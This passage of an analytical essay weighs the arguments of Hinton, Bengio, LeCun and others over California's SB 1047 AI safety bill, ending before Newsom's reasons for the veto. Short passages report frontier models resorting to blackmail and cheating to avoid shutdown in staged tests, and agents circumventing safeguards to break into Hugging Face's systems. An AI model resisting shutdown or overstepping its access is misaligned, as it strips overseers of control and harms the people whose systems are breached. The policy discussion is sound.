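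Andreessen Horowitz's warning about start-ups was also mistaken. It told Wiener that "anyone who has access to a covered model and modifies it in any way" would be subject to the law. Even in the July text, the duties fell on developers, and a person who modified a model became a developer only by exceeding the fine-tuning threshold. The firm also said that start-ups routinely spend more than $100 million on training, but its evidence was that several had raised that much from investors, not that they had spent it on computing for a single model.

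Wiener's reassurances were also incomplete. He said that developers would not be responsible if somebody turned an open-source model into effectively a different one, according to MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024). That was true only of very large modifications. Removing safeguards is so cheap that someone who wanted to misuse the successor would stay far below both fine-tuning thresholds. The company that had published the weights was still responsible for foreseeing cheap and dangerous changes.

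How much this added to existing law is harder to judge. Brookings noted that AI developers already owed reasonable care under ordinary negligence law, and argued that the bill mostly clarified what that duty required. But the clarifications all worked against developers who released their weights. Developers had to consider how people might modify the model, so they could not rely on its refusals of harmful requests. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could compare its protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models, which might keep their weights private and watch for misuse. The bill also voided any contract term that waived liability for violations or shifted it to users, so the publisher of a covered model could not have counted on the liability disclaimers that open-source licences routinely contain.

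SB 1047 would have required developers to tell the attorney general each year how their precautions might fail. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, the policy writer Dean Ball, who thought Hinton's word was nowhere near enough evidence for such a law, wrote that he expected lawyers to use these statements against companies that published weights. He feared the result would be "in essence, strict liability". That overstates the risk, because whether a developer had broken the law would have depended partly on how rigorously it had tested its model. A company whose tests found no dangerous capability, even after experts had tried to bring one out by fine-tuning, would have had a strong defence if it published the weights.

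The difficult case is a model that tests show could, without its safeguards, help someone kill thousands of people. A company that kept the weights private could argue that filters, monitoring and the power to block accounts reduced the risk to a reasonable level, but one that wanted to publish them would have to remove the capability itself, by a method that cheap fine-tuning could not reverse. If it couldn't do that, the bill would probably have prohibited the release.

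## Hinton and Bengio's case for SB 1047

Hinton and Bengio endorsed SB 1047 on the day Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and kept supporting it as he amended it. Their first statements appeared in his office's press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*. Hinton asked for "legislation with real teeth" and said California was a natural place to start because the technology had taken off there. Bengio called the bill "a major step toward the requirements that I've recommended to legislators". He had also recommended licences for the most capable models, but Wiener left these out of the bill.

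### The letter of 7 August

They made their fullest joint case on 7 August 2024, in a letter to Governor Newsom and the leaders of both houses of the legislature, which they shared first with TIME. Their co-signatories were Stuart Russell, who had testified beside Bengio in 2023, and Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who founded Creative Commons. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, relied on five premises:

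1. AI could plausibly cause severe harm within years.
2. Companies under commercial pressure will not reliably keep voluntary safety promises.
3. SB 1047 contains the "bare minimum" of effective regulation.
4. Its costs fall only on the largest developers.
5. Congress will not act.

They concluded that California should pass the bill with its basic measures intact.

The signatories feared that people would use AI to attack critical infrastructure or develop weapons, and that companies would build agents able to act without human direction. They admitted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but called them "probable and significant enough" to justify testing and precautions. Some investors had dismissed the dangers as science fiction. The signatories replied that, if so, companies should not mind being accountable for preventing them. This reply is weaker than it sounds,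 because a company must pay for tests, audits and lawyers whether or not the danger is real.

Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, published that July, had given a better reason for acting early. He argued that nobody knew how to ensure that an AI smarter than humans would behave as its developers intended, or when one would arrive, while laws and treaties can take many years. A government that waited for proof might therefore legislate too late. The argument supports starting early, but it doesn't settle what the law should require.

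**Voluntary promises.** Leading developers had already promised the White House that they would test their models. The signatories did not trust companies to keep such promises when they had "massive incentives to do otherwise", and cited Boeing as a warning against letting an industry regulate itself. They also argued that whistleblowers needed protection, citing employees' accounts of "reckless" development at some AI companies. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two California Democrats in Congress who opposed the bill, supported its whistleblower protections.

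The signatories called SB 1047 the "bare minimum", a phrase the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had used in June. To justify it, they noted that Wiener had left out licensing, official permission before training or release, and strict liability, and that the bill relied on companies to assess their own risks. They didn't mention that it also required outside audits and prohibited the release of unreasonably dangerous models.

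Eight days later Wiener dropped the new regulator from the bill and restricted lawsuits brought before any harm had occurred. If the earlier text was the minimum, the amended text fell below it. Wiener told KQED that he would not agree to amendments that made the bill weak, and Hinton and Bengio still supported it. They presumably saw testing, safeguards and whistleblower protection as the essential parts, although the letter did not specify which measures were "basic".

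The bill would cover only models costing more than $100 million to train, and the signatories considered its rules less restrictive than those in Europe and China. They did not expect companies to leave, since the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. These are good answers to the claim that start-ups would have to comply, but a start-up that builds on somebody else's open-weight model could still lose if the developer kept the next one private. Lofgren and Eshoo raised this indirect harm on 19 August, when they warned that the bill would push developers towards closed models.

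The signatories would have preferred federal rules, but Congress was gridlocked. The Supreme Court had also just overturned the Chevron doctrine, under which judges deferred to federal agencies' reading of unclear laws, so agencies had less room to act. Lofgren and Eshoo still thought California should leave the matter to Congress. They pointed out that someone could publish a modified model in another state and Californians could download it. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, which co-sponsored the bill, wrote *Setting the Record Straight* in reply to an earlier letter from the two and six colleagues. It argued that Congress could override California whenever it passed its own law.

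The four professors also wrote that striking out the bill's basic measures would be a "historic mistake", and predicted that this would become "even more evident within a year", when companies released more capable systems. Companies did release more capable systems, and in a 2025 statement published by Encode, Bengio cited evidence that frontier models could resort to blackmail and cheating to avoid being shut down. But the blackmail had occurred in staged tests, and no AI system caused harm on the scale defined in SB 1047 within the year.

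Reports two years later supported their warning about autonomous agents. According to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, Wiener and two legislators from other states responded in September 2026 to reports that OpenAI's agents had circumvented safeguards and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Showing that the defeat of SB 1047 was a mistake would also require evidence that the bill's tests and safeguards would have prevented such incidents.

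### Bengio's article in Fortune

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in Fortune that the bill would harm American AI. Bengio (2024) replied in the same magazine with *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* on 15 August, the day Wiener announced his amendments. He repeated much of the letter and added that legal duties would "level the competitive playing field", because a careful company would no longer compete against rivals that ignored their promises.

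Bengio wrote that society cannot let corporations "grade their own homework", yet he praised the bill for relying on self-assessment. These positions are consistent only if someone else can check the companies' assessments, as the bill's outside auditors would have done.

Bengio said that he had supported open source all his life but did not consider it "an end in itself". He gave the example of an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. The developer's terms prohibited this, but nobody could withdraw the model. The example shows how little a licence can do after release. It is less useful as an argument for SB 1047, because the bill would almost certainly not have covered the model. Image generators cost far less than $100 million to train, and the abuse, however serious, was not a "critical harm" under the bill.

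Bengio's case for restricting weights was about later models. In his July essay he accepted that open release might currently do more good than harm to safety, because academics could study the models, which did not yet seem capable of catastrophe. He expected that balance to change, and asked whether anyone would publish the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus. He also rejected LeCun's argument that good people's AI would defeat bad people's AI, because an attacker could develop a biological weapon in secret and release it before defenders had a cure.

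In Bengio's view, the threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous to publish should be set "through a democratic process", instead of by "whichever AI company is most reckless or overconfident". SB 1047 only partly achieved this, because each company would still make the first assessment of its own model. A democratic process could also lead to openness, so Bengio still needed the evidence about risk to argue for a particular decision.

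He recognised that keeping weights private could concentrate power. To address this, he proposed making developers include independent scientists and civil society in their governance and giving trusted researchers supervised access to the models, but SB 1047 required neither.

### Two letters in September

Once the bill had passed both houses, Hinton and Bengio joined other academics in urging Newsom to sign it. Russell, Yu, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, said they had differing views about the bill and the risks. They noted that at a summit in Seoul that May, developers had promised not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. SB 1047's ban on unreasonably dangerous releases was therefore close to a commitment the companies had already made.

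The academics also answered the view, which LeCun shared, that the law should regulate only the uses of AI. They asked what the "application" would be if a criminal used a model to cause mass casualties. The criminal is responsible, but punishing him afterwards doesn't prevent the attack, whereas the developer could have made it harder.

They were less convincing on liability. They argued that liability would stop a company from releasing a model only if the company itself believed the risk of catastrophe was too high. But a company might also hold back because it feared a mistaken verdict or the cost of a trial. That fear would deter publishers of open weights the most.

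On 9 September, current and former employees of leading AI companies published a statement supporting the bill. They warned that the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons easier to obtain, and said it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*. Axios reported around 120 signatories, while Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reported 113. Tech.co also cited the San Francisco Standard's count of 37 signatories who worked for companies opposing the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta.

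These employees were well placed to know whether the tests were practical, and 37 of them were contradicting their own employers. They were also a small, self-selected group, so their statement is weak evidence of what most of their colleagues thought. Sixteen months after leaving Google, Hinton signed as a former member of its AI research group, Google Brain. The bill's sponsors later listed "over 70 academic researchers" and "120+ employees at frontier AI companies" as separate groups of supporters, though Hinton belonged to both.

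### How the campaign used their names

In February Wiener's office introduced Hinton and Bengio as the two most highly cited machine learning researchers in the world. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, released in late August, called them the "top two most cited AI researchers of all time" and the "Godfathers of AI". The office reprinted Hinton's February remark about "real teeth" in that release and again after the veto. Wiener had by then removed some of the bill's enforcement provisions, but neither release mentioned that Hinton had been talking about an earlier, stricter version. Hinton's signature on the September letters is better evidence that he supported the final bill.

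The sponsors gave the August letter its own page on their campaign website. Gandhi told the bill's congressional opponents to listen first to the experts "who laid the very foundation for the field". LeCun, who had also helped lay that foundation, opposed the bill. Journalists also treated the dispute as a contest of reputations. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) set the two "godfathers" against Li, the "godmother of AI". Opponents appealed to reputation too, and R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* cited academics from "world-leading universities" on their side.

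Bengio worked closely with the campaign. In a note under his article, Fortune disclosed that Wiener's office had "facilitated" the piece, but did not explain what that involved. The article and the August letter share several phrases, including a warning of "profound consequences for current and future generations". After the veto, the sponsors used *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) to offer journalists interviews with Bengio, Lessig and Russell through a contact at the Center for AI Safety. According to Fortune (2024), the center received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to the effective altruism movement.

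None of this shows that anyone paid Bengio for his support or supplied his opinions. He had asked the Senate for stricter rules in July 2023, two months before Wiener published even an outline. But the letter, the article and the press releases repeated much the same testimony, in some cases with help from the bill's author, so legislators should not have counted each as a separate expert judgement.

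### A danger without a probability

The August signatories called the risks "probable" but gave no figure and no method for reaching one. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (July 2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued that forecasters can only guess at the probability of human extinction caused by AI, because there are no past cases and no reliable theory. Insurers, by contrast, can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid strike from physics.

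Guesses about the risk vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median "superforecaster", a person with a strong record of prediction, gave 0.38%. A good record on ordinary questions doesn't show whom to trust about rare disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined two forecasters, one who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one question in a hundred, and then only slightly. Telling them apart reliably with a standard scoring rule would take about 100 million forecasts.

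They concluded from this that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a guess does not meet that standard. They gave restrictions on open models as an example of a policy that imposes large and uneven burdens.

Bengio had conceded in his July essay that nobody had a quantitative model of the risk. He cited a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5%, and said such figures were an important signal but could not justify policy on their own. He thought 5% was far too high to dismiss as a version of Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such surveys, partly because researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to respond. A reader of their essay replied that without an estimate of the risk, nobody can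 be confident that restrictions are unnecessary.

SB 1047 also covered disasters smaller than extinction, such as very costly cyberattacks, and history is some guide to those. The NotPetya attack of 2017 did roughly $10 billion of damage without any help from AI. Nobody had measured how much a frontier model would increase the likelihood of another such attack. The August letter would have been stronger with evidence on that narrower question.

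Lofgren and Eshoo made the more practical objection that the science of testing was too immature to support a law. They wanted to control the physical materials needed for weapons instead. Gandhi answered that companies had already promised to run such tests and that federal guidance had come out in July. Bengio's international report later described the choice between acting early and waiting more evenly than the letter had. As quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), it warned that early measures "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", but that waiting could leave society unprepared.

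### Fame and expertise

Citation counts measure a researcher's influence on other researchers, not their understanding of negligence law, biological weapons or the cost of compliance. Bengio acknowledged in his 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he was "not an ethics expert" and that judging these risks required expertise "not just in AI". Narayanan and Kapoor add that specialists tend to forecast worse than people trained in forecasting. Lofgren and Eshoo claimed authority from their legislative work. They had helped to write the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and the House science committee, on which both had served, had held fifteen hearings dealing with AI risks since 2019.

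The bill's supporters could reply that they had not relied only on computer scientists. Lessig signed the August letter, and at least five law professors signed the academics' letter in September. AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley expert on Silicon Valley's economy, also signed the September letter. She thought modest regulation would not drive the industry away, and her view on that question was more relevant than Hinton's.

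Hinton's and Bengio's expertise mattered most on technical questions, such as how quickly models were improving and whether anyone could reliably control them. But LeCun was also an expert on those questions, and he thought the danger was remote.

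## LeCun's campaign against SB 1047

LeCun argued against SB 1047 mostly in short posts on X between June and September 2024, while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. He made strong predictions but rarely referred to the bill's text, so some of his arguments are easier to test in the longer versions his allies wrote.

### The posts

*California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) reports that in June LeCun asked whether the bill would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry". He argued that start-ups and university researchers depended on open-source AI. "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die," he wrote, and called this prospect "pretty apocalyptic".

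On 1 July, LeCun attacked Dan Hendrycks, the head of the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm had co-sponsored the bill. He described Hendrycks as the bill's author and the guru of an apocalyptic cult. A summary from the same day, *Yann LeCun Labels California SB1047 Author as "Doomsday Cult Master"* (2024), mistakenly identified his target as the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt.

In a post on 12 July, LeCun endorsed an "excellent argument" by Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded Google Brain. LeCun called SB 1047 "ignominious" and said it "would essentially kill open source AI" and greatly slow or stop innovation. The post is reproduced in *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* (Hetzner, 2024).

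On 11 September LeCun criticised the statement by current and former employees of AI companies, which Hinton had also signed. He wrote that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do, and blamed their inexperience, their naivety about "how difficult the next steps in AI will be", and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead". These criticisms fit the employees better than Hinton, who was 76 and no longer had an employer, though VentureBeat presented them as a rebuke to him.

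### Regulating applications instead of research

LeCun wanted the law to regulate how people use AI, and had objected to regulating research and development based on an arbitrary computing threshold. Ng gave the fullest version of this argument in *Blenders Versus Bombs*. He wrote that an electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would close down or build motors too weak to be useful. He therefore argued that governments should regulate the blender and the bomb rather than the motor.

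Ng and LeCun were right that SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, regulated the technology. Under the bill, a developer's duties began before it trained a covered model, when nobody had yet chosen a use for it. Andreessen Horowitz added that the duties would apply even to a developer that never sold its model.

The analogy fails on liability. SB 1047 never made developers liable for every harmful use, and its final version held a developer responsible for a catastrophe only if it had broken its duties and its model had caused or materially enabled the harm. A motor also adds nothing to a bomb-maker's knowledge, whereas a capable model might supply a step that an attacker could not work out alone.

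Ng pointed out that nobody knew how to stop people from removing an open model's safeguards by fine-tuning, and that users regularly tricked closed models into giving harmful answers too. He concluded that the bill required developers to do the impossible. That was a reasonable complaint about the version he was criticising, whose requirement Wiener later softened to a duty of reasonable care. But if safeguards are so easy to remove, a developer has more reason to find out what its model can do before publishing it.

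The word "research" also made the bill sound broader than it was. Wiener (2024) wrote on 1 July, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, that no publicly released model had yet used 10²⁶ operations, the bill's threshold. A computing threshold is a crude measure of danger, but this one excluded almost all AI research.

### Liability and open release

LeCun had a stronger case when he warned that liability would discourage companies from publishing weights. Critics feared that Meta in particular might stop, as Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported from Wiener's meeting with a sceptical audience at Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups.

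Meta itself made the same argument. In June, Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer for policy, sent Wiener a five-page letter, which the Washington Examiner quoted in *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Sherman wrote that Meta shared Wiener's goal of safe development, but that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and required them to meet standards that did not exist.

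Meta also objected that many companies and people help build an AI system, so the original developer should not necessarily be held responsible for how it behaves. The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies* accepted this where a user has retrained a model on their own computer, but noted that nearly everyone uses AI through the company that made and controls it. The objection is therefore weak for a service like ChatGPT and much stronger for a model like Llama, whose weights anyone can download and retrain.

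Wiener replied that the bill added little. He wrote that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer under ordinary law, while SB 1047 let only the attorney general sue, and only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs." This understated the attorney general's power, because the text at that time still let the attorney general act before any harm had happened. Three weeks later, Anthropic asked Wiener to remove that power.

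Andreessen Horowitz disputed the comparison with existing law. It pointed out that contracts between developers and users often prevent negligence claims for purely economic losses. It also warned that a court could order a developer to shut down or delete a model, leaving start-ups that relied on it without a model to run. That risk is greater for customers of closed models, because the owner can switch the model off for everyone, while copies of an open model stay on other people's computers.

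There was some evidence that regulation could make a company hold models back. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August that companies might not release models in California. She noted that Meta had recently decided to withhold its advanced multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from Europe (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Andreessen Horowitz had used the same example five days earlier. Meta's decision shows that it would withhold a model over regulation, but Meta was also campaigning against the bill, so its threats and decisions were not neutral evidence of how other developers would behave.

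LeCun overstated the threat when he claimed that SB 1047 would "essentially kill" open-source AI. The bill did not apply to models below its thresholds, and among larger ones it would probably have prohibited open release only for those with a truly dangerous capability that cheap fine-tuning could unlock. That is a real restriction on openness, but it would have affected only a small number of future models.

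People with no stake in Llama shared the concern. In April Jeremy Howard, a researcher who helped develop the standard method of fine-tuning language models, argued in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024) that restricting open development could make AI less safe. Mozilla (2024) wrote to Wiener on 8 August with Hugging Face and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that publishes its models. They had "deep concerns" but, unlike LeCun in his posts, also discussed the bill's possible benefits and praised Wiener's team for its openness to changes.

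### The kill switch

Several of LeCun's allies said the bill required a kill switch in open models. If a developer had to be able to turn off every copy, it could never publish the weights.

The claim began as a fair reading of a badly drafted bill. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* objected to the requirement that developers build in a "full shutdown control". The early text it discussed did not make clear whose computers this duty covered. Supporters thought the duty obviously applied only to copies the company itself held, a view that Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* reported while the bill was still in the state Senate.

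The June amendments were meant to settle the matter, but Y Combinator still warned that the shutdown and testing rules "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development". Wiener replied in his 1 July letter that he had never meant to cover copies outside the developer's possession and that the amended bill now made this "crystal clear".

The July text was not quite clear. On 2 August Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, pointed out that it limited the duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer" but did not expressly put the same limit on covered models themselves. His reading worked only if a downloaded copy counted as the original model instead of a derivative, and the Assembly committee had clearly intended otherwise. Still, he had found a gap in the drafting, which Wiener closed later that month.

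In an August article for Fortune, Fei-Fei Li predicted that the kill switch would "devastate the open-source community". Academics at the University of California made a similar claim in an open letter, according to Lovely. The June amendments had already removed most of the basis for this claim, and after the final amendments it was false, because no developer would have had to disable a copy of its model on somebody else's computer.

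### Start-ups and universities

LeCun predicted that start-ups would "just die." His premise was sound, since most cannot afford to train a large model and must either pay for access to a closed one or adapt an open one. The head of Tulip Trials, a healthcare company, told Newsom that his firm could not do its work without open-source AI.

But SB 1047 could not have taken away the models such companies already used. Llama 3.1 was too small to be covered, and nobody can recall published weights, a fact that worried Bengio but would have protected these start-ups. At worst they would have lost free access to some later, more capable models, and might have fallen behind competitors that could pay for closed ones. That would have been a serious commercial disadvantage, but it would not have ended the industry.

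Li argued that the bill would "cripple public sector and academic AI research" because academics depend on collaboration and access to models. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* quoted her alongside Ion Stoica of Berkeley, who thought the bill would make the world less safe. Academics could still have studied every model below the threshold, and the bill proposed a public computing cluster for them. But researchers need the weights to examine the inside of the most advanced models, and Li was right that fewer companies might provide them.

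Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face described a more specific problem to Goldman. He supported the aim of making developers accountable, but noted that public bodies, charities and groups of researchers also train large models and might find compliance harder than Meta would. The $100 million threshold kept this problem small in 2024, when few such groups could have spent that much on one model.

Bengio replied to Li in Fortune. He welcomed her call for a "moonshot mentality" in AI but thought a moonshot also needed rigorous safety protocols. His reply did little to reassure universities that wanted the weights of future models.

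### How soon the dangers would come

In September LeCun was in effect predicting that AI companies would improve their models more slowly than they claimed and that their lead over everyone else would prove smaller than they claimed.

The employees LeCun called naive were closer to the truth about how fast AI would advance. In 2026 he described language models as superhuman at translation and some coding, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. The employees had warned in 2024 about cyberattacks as well as biological weapons, and by September 2026 legislators were responding to reports that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, one of the organisations that had written to Wiener about the bill.

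LeCun's remark about the companies' lead has held up better. The AI Security Institute estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models were only months behind the closed ones in cyber capabilities. But this also means that dangerous capabilities reach downloadable models within months, so it does not make his case for openness easier to argue.

LeCun still says that there is "simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through language models. Even if he is right, this was not a good argument against SB 1047. The bill was about mass casualties and very costly cyberattacks, and a program can help cause those without understanding the world as a person does. A model good enough at finding software flaws could be dangerous even if it failed at many things a child finds easy.

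### Cults and incumbents

LeCun's attack on Hendrycks combined a fact with an insult. The Center for AI Safety does worry about human extinction, and its political arm was one of the bill's three sponsors. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, said that much of SB 1047's detail came from those sponsors. But Wiener was the bill's author, and he and leaders of the other two sponsors, Economic Security California and Encode Justice, told Lovely that they were far more concerned about catastrophes short of extinction.

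LeCun's post gave readers a reason to distrust Hendrycks but didn't help them judge the bill. Legislators would still have had to decide whether $100 million models should undergo safety tests, even if every supporter had belonged to a doomsday cult. Andrew Ng also accused the bill's backers of using "science fiction narratives", but he explained what he thought was wrong with the bill.

The other suspicion was that large companies wanted regulation to protect themselves from competition. Before SB 1047, LeCun had warned in a post aimed at Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell that regulating open research could leave a few companies in control of AI. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* reported that he considered this the most dangerous outcome.

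This was mostly wrong about who wanted SB 1047. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found no Big Tech company publicly supporting the bill. Google opposed it unless amended, IBM opposed it outright, and the other leading developers either lobbied against it or belonged to trade groups that did. OpenAI came out against it in August. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, supported the bill, and Anthropic decided after the amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Neither had started the campaign for it.

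The law could still have helped companies that didn't ask for it, because firms that keep their weights private would have found it easier to show reasonable care. LeCun's warning about concentrated power makes sense as a prediction of that effect, but the companies' conduct gives little support to the idea that they designed it.

### Who worked with whom

Meta, the investors and the academics ran overlapping campaigns. Meta lobbied on its own behalf. After the legislature passed the bill, the company issued an unsigned statement, quoted by CalMatters (2024), that called SB 1047 "well intended" but not ready. Andreessen Horowitz set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives. Y Combinator, run by Garry Tan, organised a letter from start-up founders.

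That letter claimed that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this "categorically false", since perjury requires knowingly lying. Andreessen Horowitz defended a milder version of the claim, arguing that executives would have to swear to uncertain judgements about risk and that the fear of prosecution would make them cautious. Wiener removed the perjury clause in August, though even with that clause the bill would not have sent developers to jail for honest mistakes.

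Financial ties and shared memberships linked many of the opponents. Marc Andreessen, a founder of Andreessen Horowitz, sat on Meta's board. His firm had recently invested in Li's start-up, and Lovely complained that Fortune had not disclosed this when it ran Li's article. Meta and IBM had founded the AI Alliance in 2023. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator both owned stakes in OpenAI, although they said they were defending small companies. These ties gave the opponents shared interests, but they do not show that anyone dictated Li's or LeCun's opinions.

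The best account of how the bill's opponents divided the work is Ng's *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, in which he thanked his allies after the veto. He wrote that Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz had organised "significant community efforts" and that Tan had organised Y Combinator against the bill. He credited Li and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI with making connections with politicians, and described LeCun as "a powerful advocate for open research and open source". Ng was celebrating with friends and may have exaggerated their influence, but he had no obvious reason to confuse their roles.

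LeCun also signed an open letter asking Newsom for a veto, and its wording links it to the investors. The *Open Letter* warned that SB 1047 would "stifle open-source AI development and have a downstream chilling effect" on investment and small businesses. Andreessen Horowitz had used the same sentence, except for the last few words, in its own letter that June. Whoever drafted the veto letter almost certainly copied the firm's text or worked from a common source. By mid-September the veto letter had 228 entries, at least four of them duplicates, and its signatories included three Meta employees and three people from Andreessen Horowitz and its cryptocurrency arm.

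LeCun's main role was therefore to lend his authority as a Turing laureate to the case against the bill, as he had lent it to Andreessen Horowitz's letter to President Biden by signing it in 2023. Meta's executives and the investors handled the lobbying in Sacramento. The arrangement suited both sides because LeCun shared their views.

### LeCun's interest in the outcome

LeCun's employer, Meta, was the most prominent American publisher of open-weight models. Llama 3.1 fell short of SB 1047's threshold, but a successor might have met it, and Meta would then have had to decide whether it could defend releasing the weights. As a senior Meta scientist, LeCun had a conflict of interest in arguing against the bill, even if he was sincere. His remark that "Meta will be fine" played down that conflict. Meta could have survived by keeping its models private, but it would have had to give up a strategy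 it had invested in heavily.

LeCun's defenders can reply that he had held these views for years. In 2021, nearly two years before Meta released the first Llama, he told the news agency AFP that he generally favoured "regulating a particular application rather than a technology" (The Star, *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech*, 2021). The interview shows he did not invent his argument to protect Llama, but it cannot rule out his employer's influence, because he had worked for Facebook since 2013.

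LeCun's statements after he left Meta are better evidence. He left after 12 years, as Mark Zuckerberg turned the company towards the kind of AI that LeCun considered a dead end (Olson, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over AI Godfather*). With no Meta products to defend, he told a United Nations conference in 2026 that people were exaggerating the dangers of AI and that the resulting regulation could destroy open-source alternatives. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) includes a transcript.

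His tone in 2024 also suggests that Meta did not script his comments. Meta's letter praised Wiener's aims, and the company's lobbyists had to keep working with California's legislators after the vote. A communications department would hardly have used the word "ignominious", let alone attacked Hendrycks.

LeCun's conflict of interest is a reason to check his claims, which anyone can do by reading the bill, but not a reason to assume he was lying. It was also a reason for him to disclose his connection to Meta, which opposed the bill. The three other Meta employees who signed the veto letter listed Meta as their affiliation. LeCun, signatory number 208, listed his professorship at New York University and left out his job at Meta.

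## The veto of SB 1047 and what the scientists' names contributed

The California legislature passed SB 1047 by wide margins. According to the legislative record, the state Senate first approved it on 21 May 2024 by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes a day later by 30 to 9.

Senate opposition grew from one vote to nine over the summer, while LeCun, Meta and the investors campaigned against the bill. Only two senators switched from yes to no, Rosilicie Ochoa Bogh, a Republican, and Josh Becker, a Democrat from Silicon Valley. Six of the nine had not voted in May. In the Assembly, seven Democrats voted no, including Jacqui Irwin, who had supported the bill in the privacy committee in June.

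### The pressure on Newsom

Governor Gavin Newsom had until the end of September to sign or veto the bill, and both sides had begun writing to him before the final votes. On 21 August Anthropic told him that the amended bill was probably a "feasible compliance burden for companies like ours", as IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* reported. Two days later, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) told legislators in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that the bill was "fundamentally flawed" and beyond repair despite the amendments.

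Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 in the week of the Assembly vote. In the group's *CA Legislature Passes AI Bill* (2024), Todd O'Boyle, one of its directors, said the bill had more in common with *Blade Runner* or *The Terminator* than with the real world. The group also cited growing opposition from "national AI leaders".

The letters from academics and AI company employees that Hinton signed came out in September, as did the veto letter that LeCun signed. The bill's sponsors also recruited more than a hundred members of SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, and the union sent Newsom its own letter. The union's letter focused on AI that copies actors' voices and takes their work, which SB 1047 did not address. The actors brought publicity but could offer Newsom little help in judging whether a model might assist a bioterrorist.

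The legislature listed 43 organisations in support of the bill and about 150 against it. These totals are a poor measure of the strength of either case, because most of the opponents were small start-ups, dozens of which had signed a single letter organised by Y Combinator. The Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce appears on both lists, and London Breed, then mayor of San Francisco, appears among the opponents.

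Newsom hinted at his thinking in mid-September, when he told the annual conference of the software company Salesforce that he worried about the bill's "chilling effect", particularly on open source. This was the closest he came in public to LeCun's argument.

### The polls

Californians' answers to pollsters depended heavily on the question. Opponents of SB 1047 published a poll that first told people the bill would create a new state agency, might make small start-ups pay heavy fines and might drive companies out of the state. More respondents then opposed the bill than supported it. The warning about small start-ups was misleading.

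Supporters responded by working with an opponent to write a poll question that both sides considered fair. In that poll, 62% of Californians supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Support was strong among Democrats and Republicans, young and old, and technology workers.

The second poll is much better evidence, because neither side could choose a question that suited it. Even so, it measured how people reacted to a short description of a bill that many of them had probably never heard of. A voter can favour safety tests for AI without caring enough to punish a governor who vetoes them. Wiener's office called public support "overwhelming", which fits the percentages, but the percentages don't show how much the issue mattered to anyone.

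### Newsom's reasons

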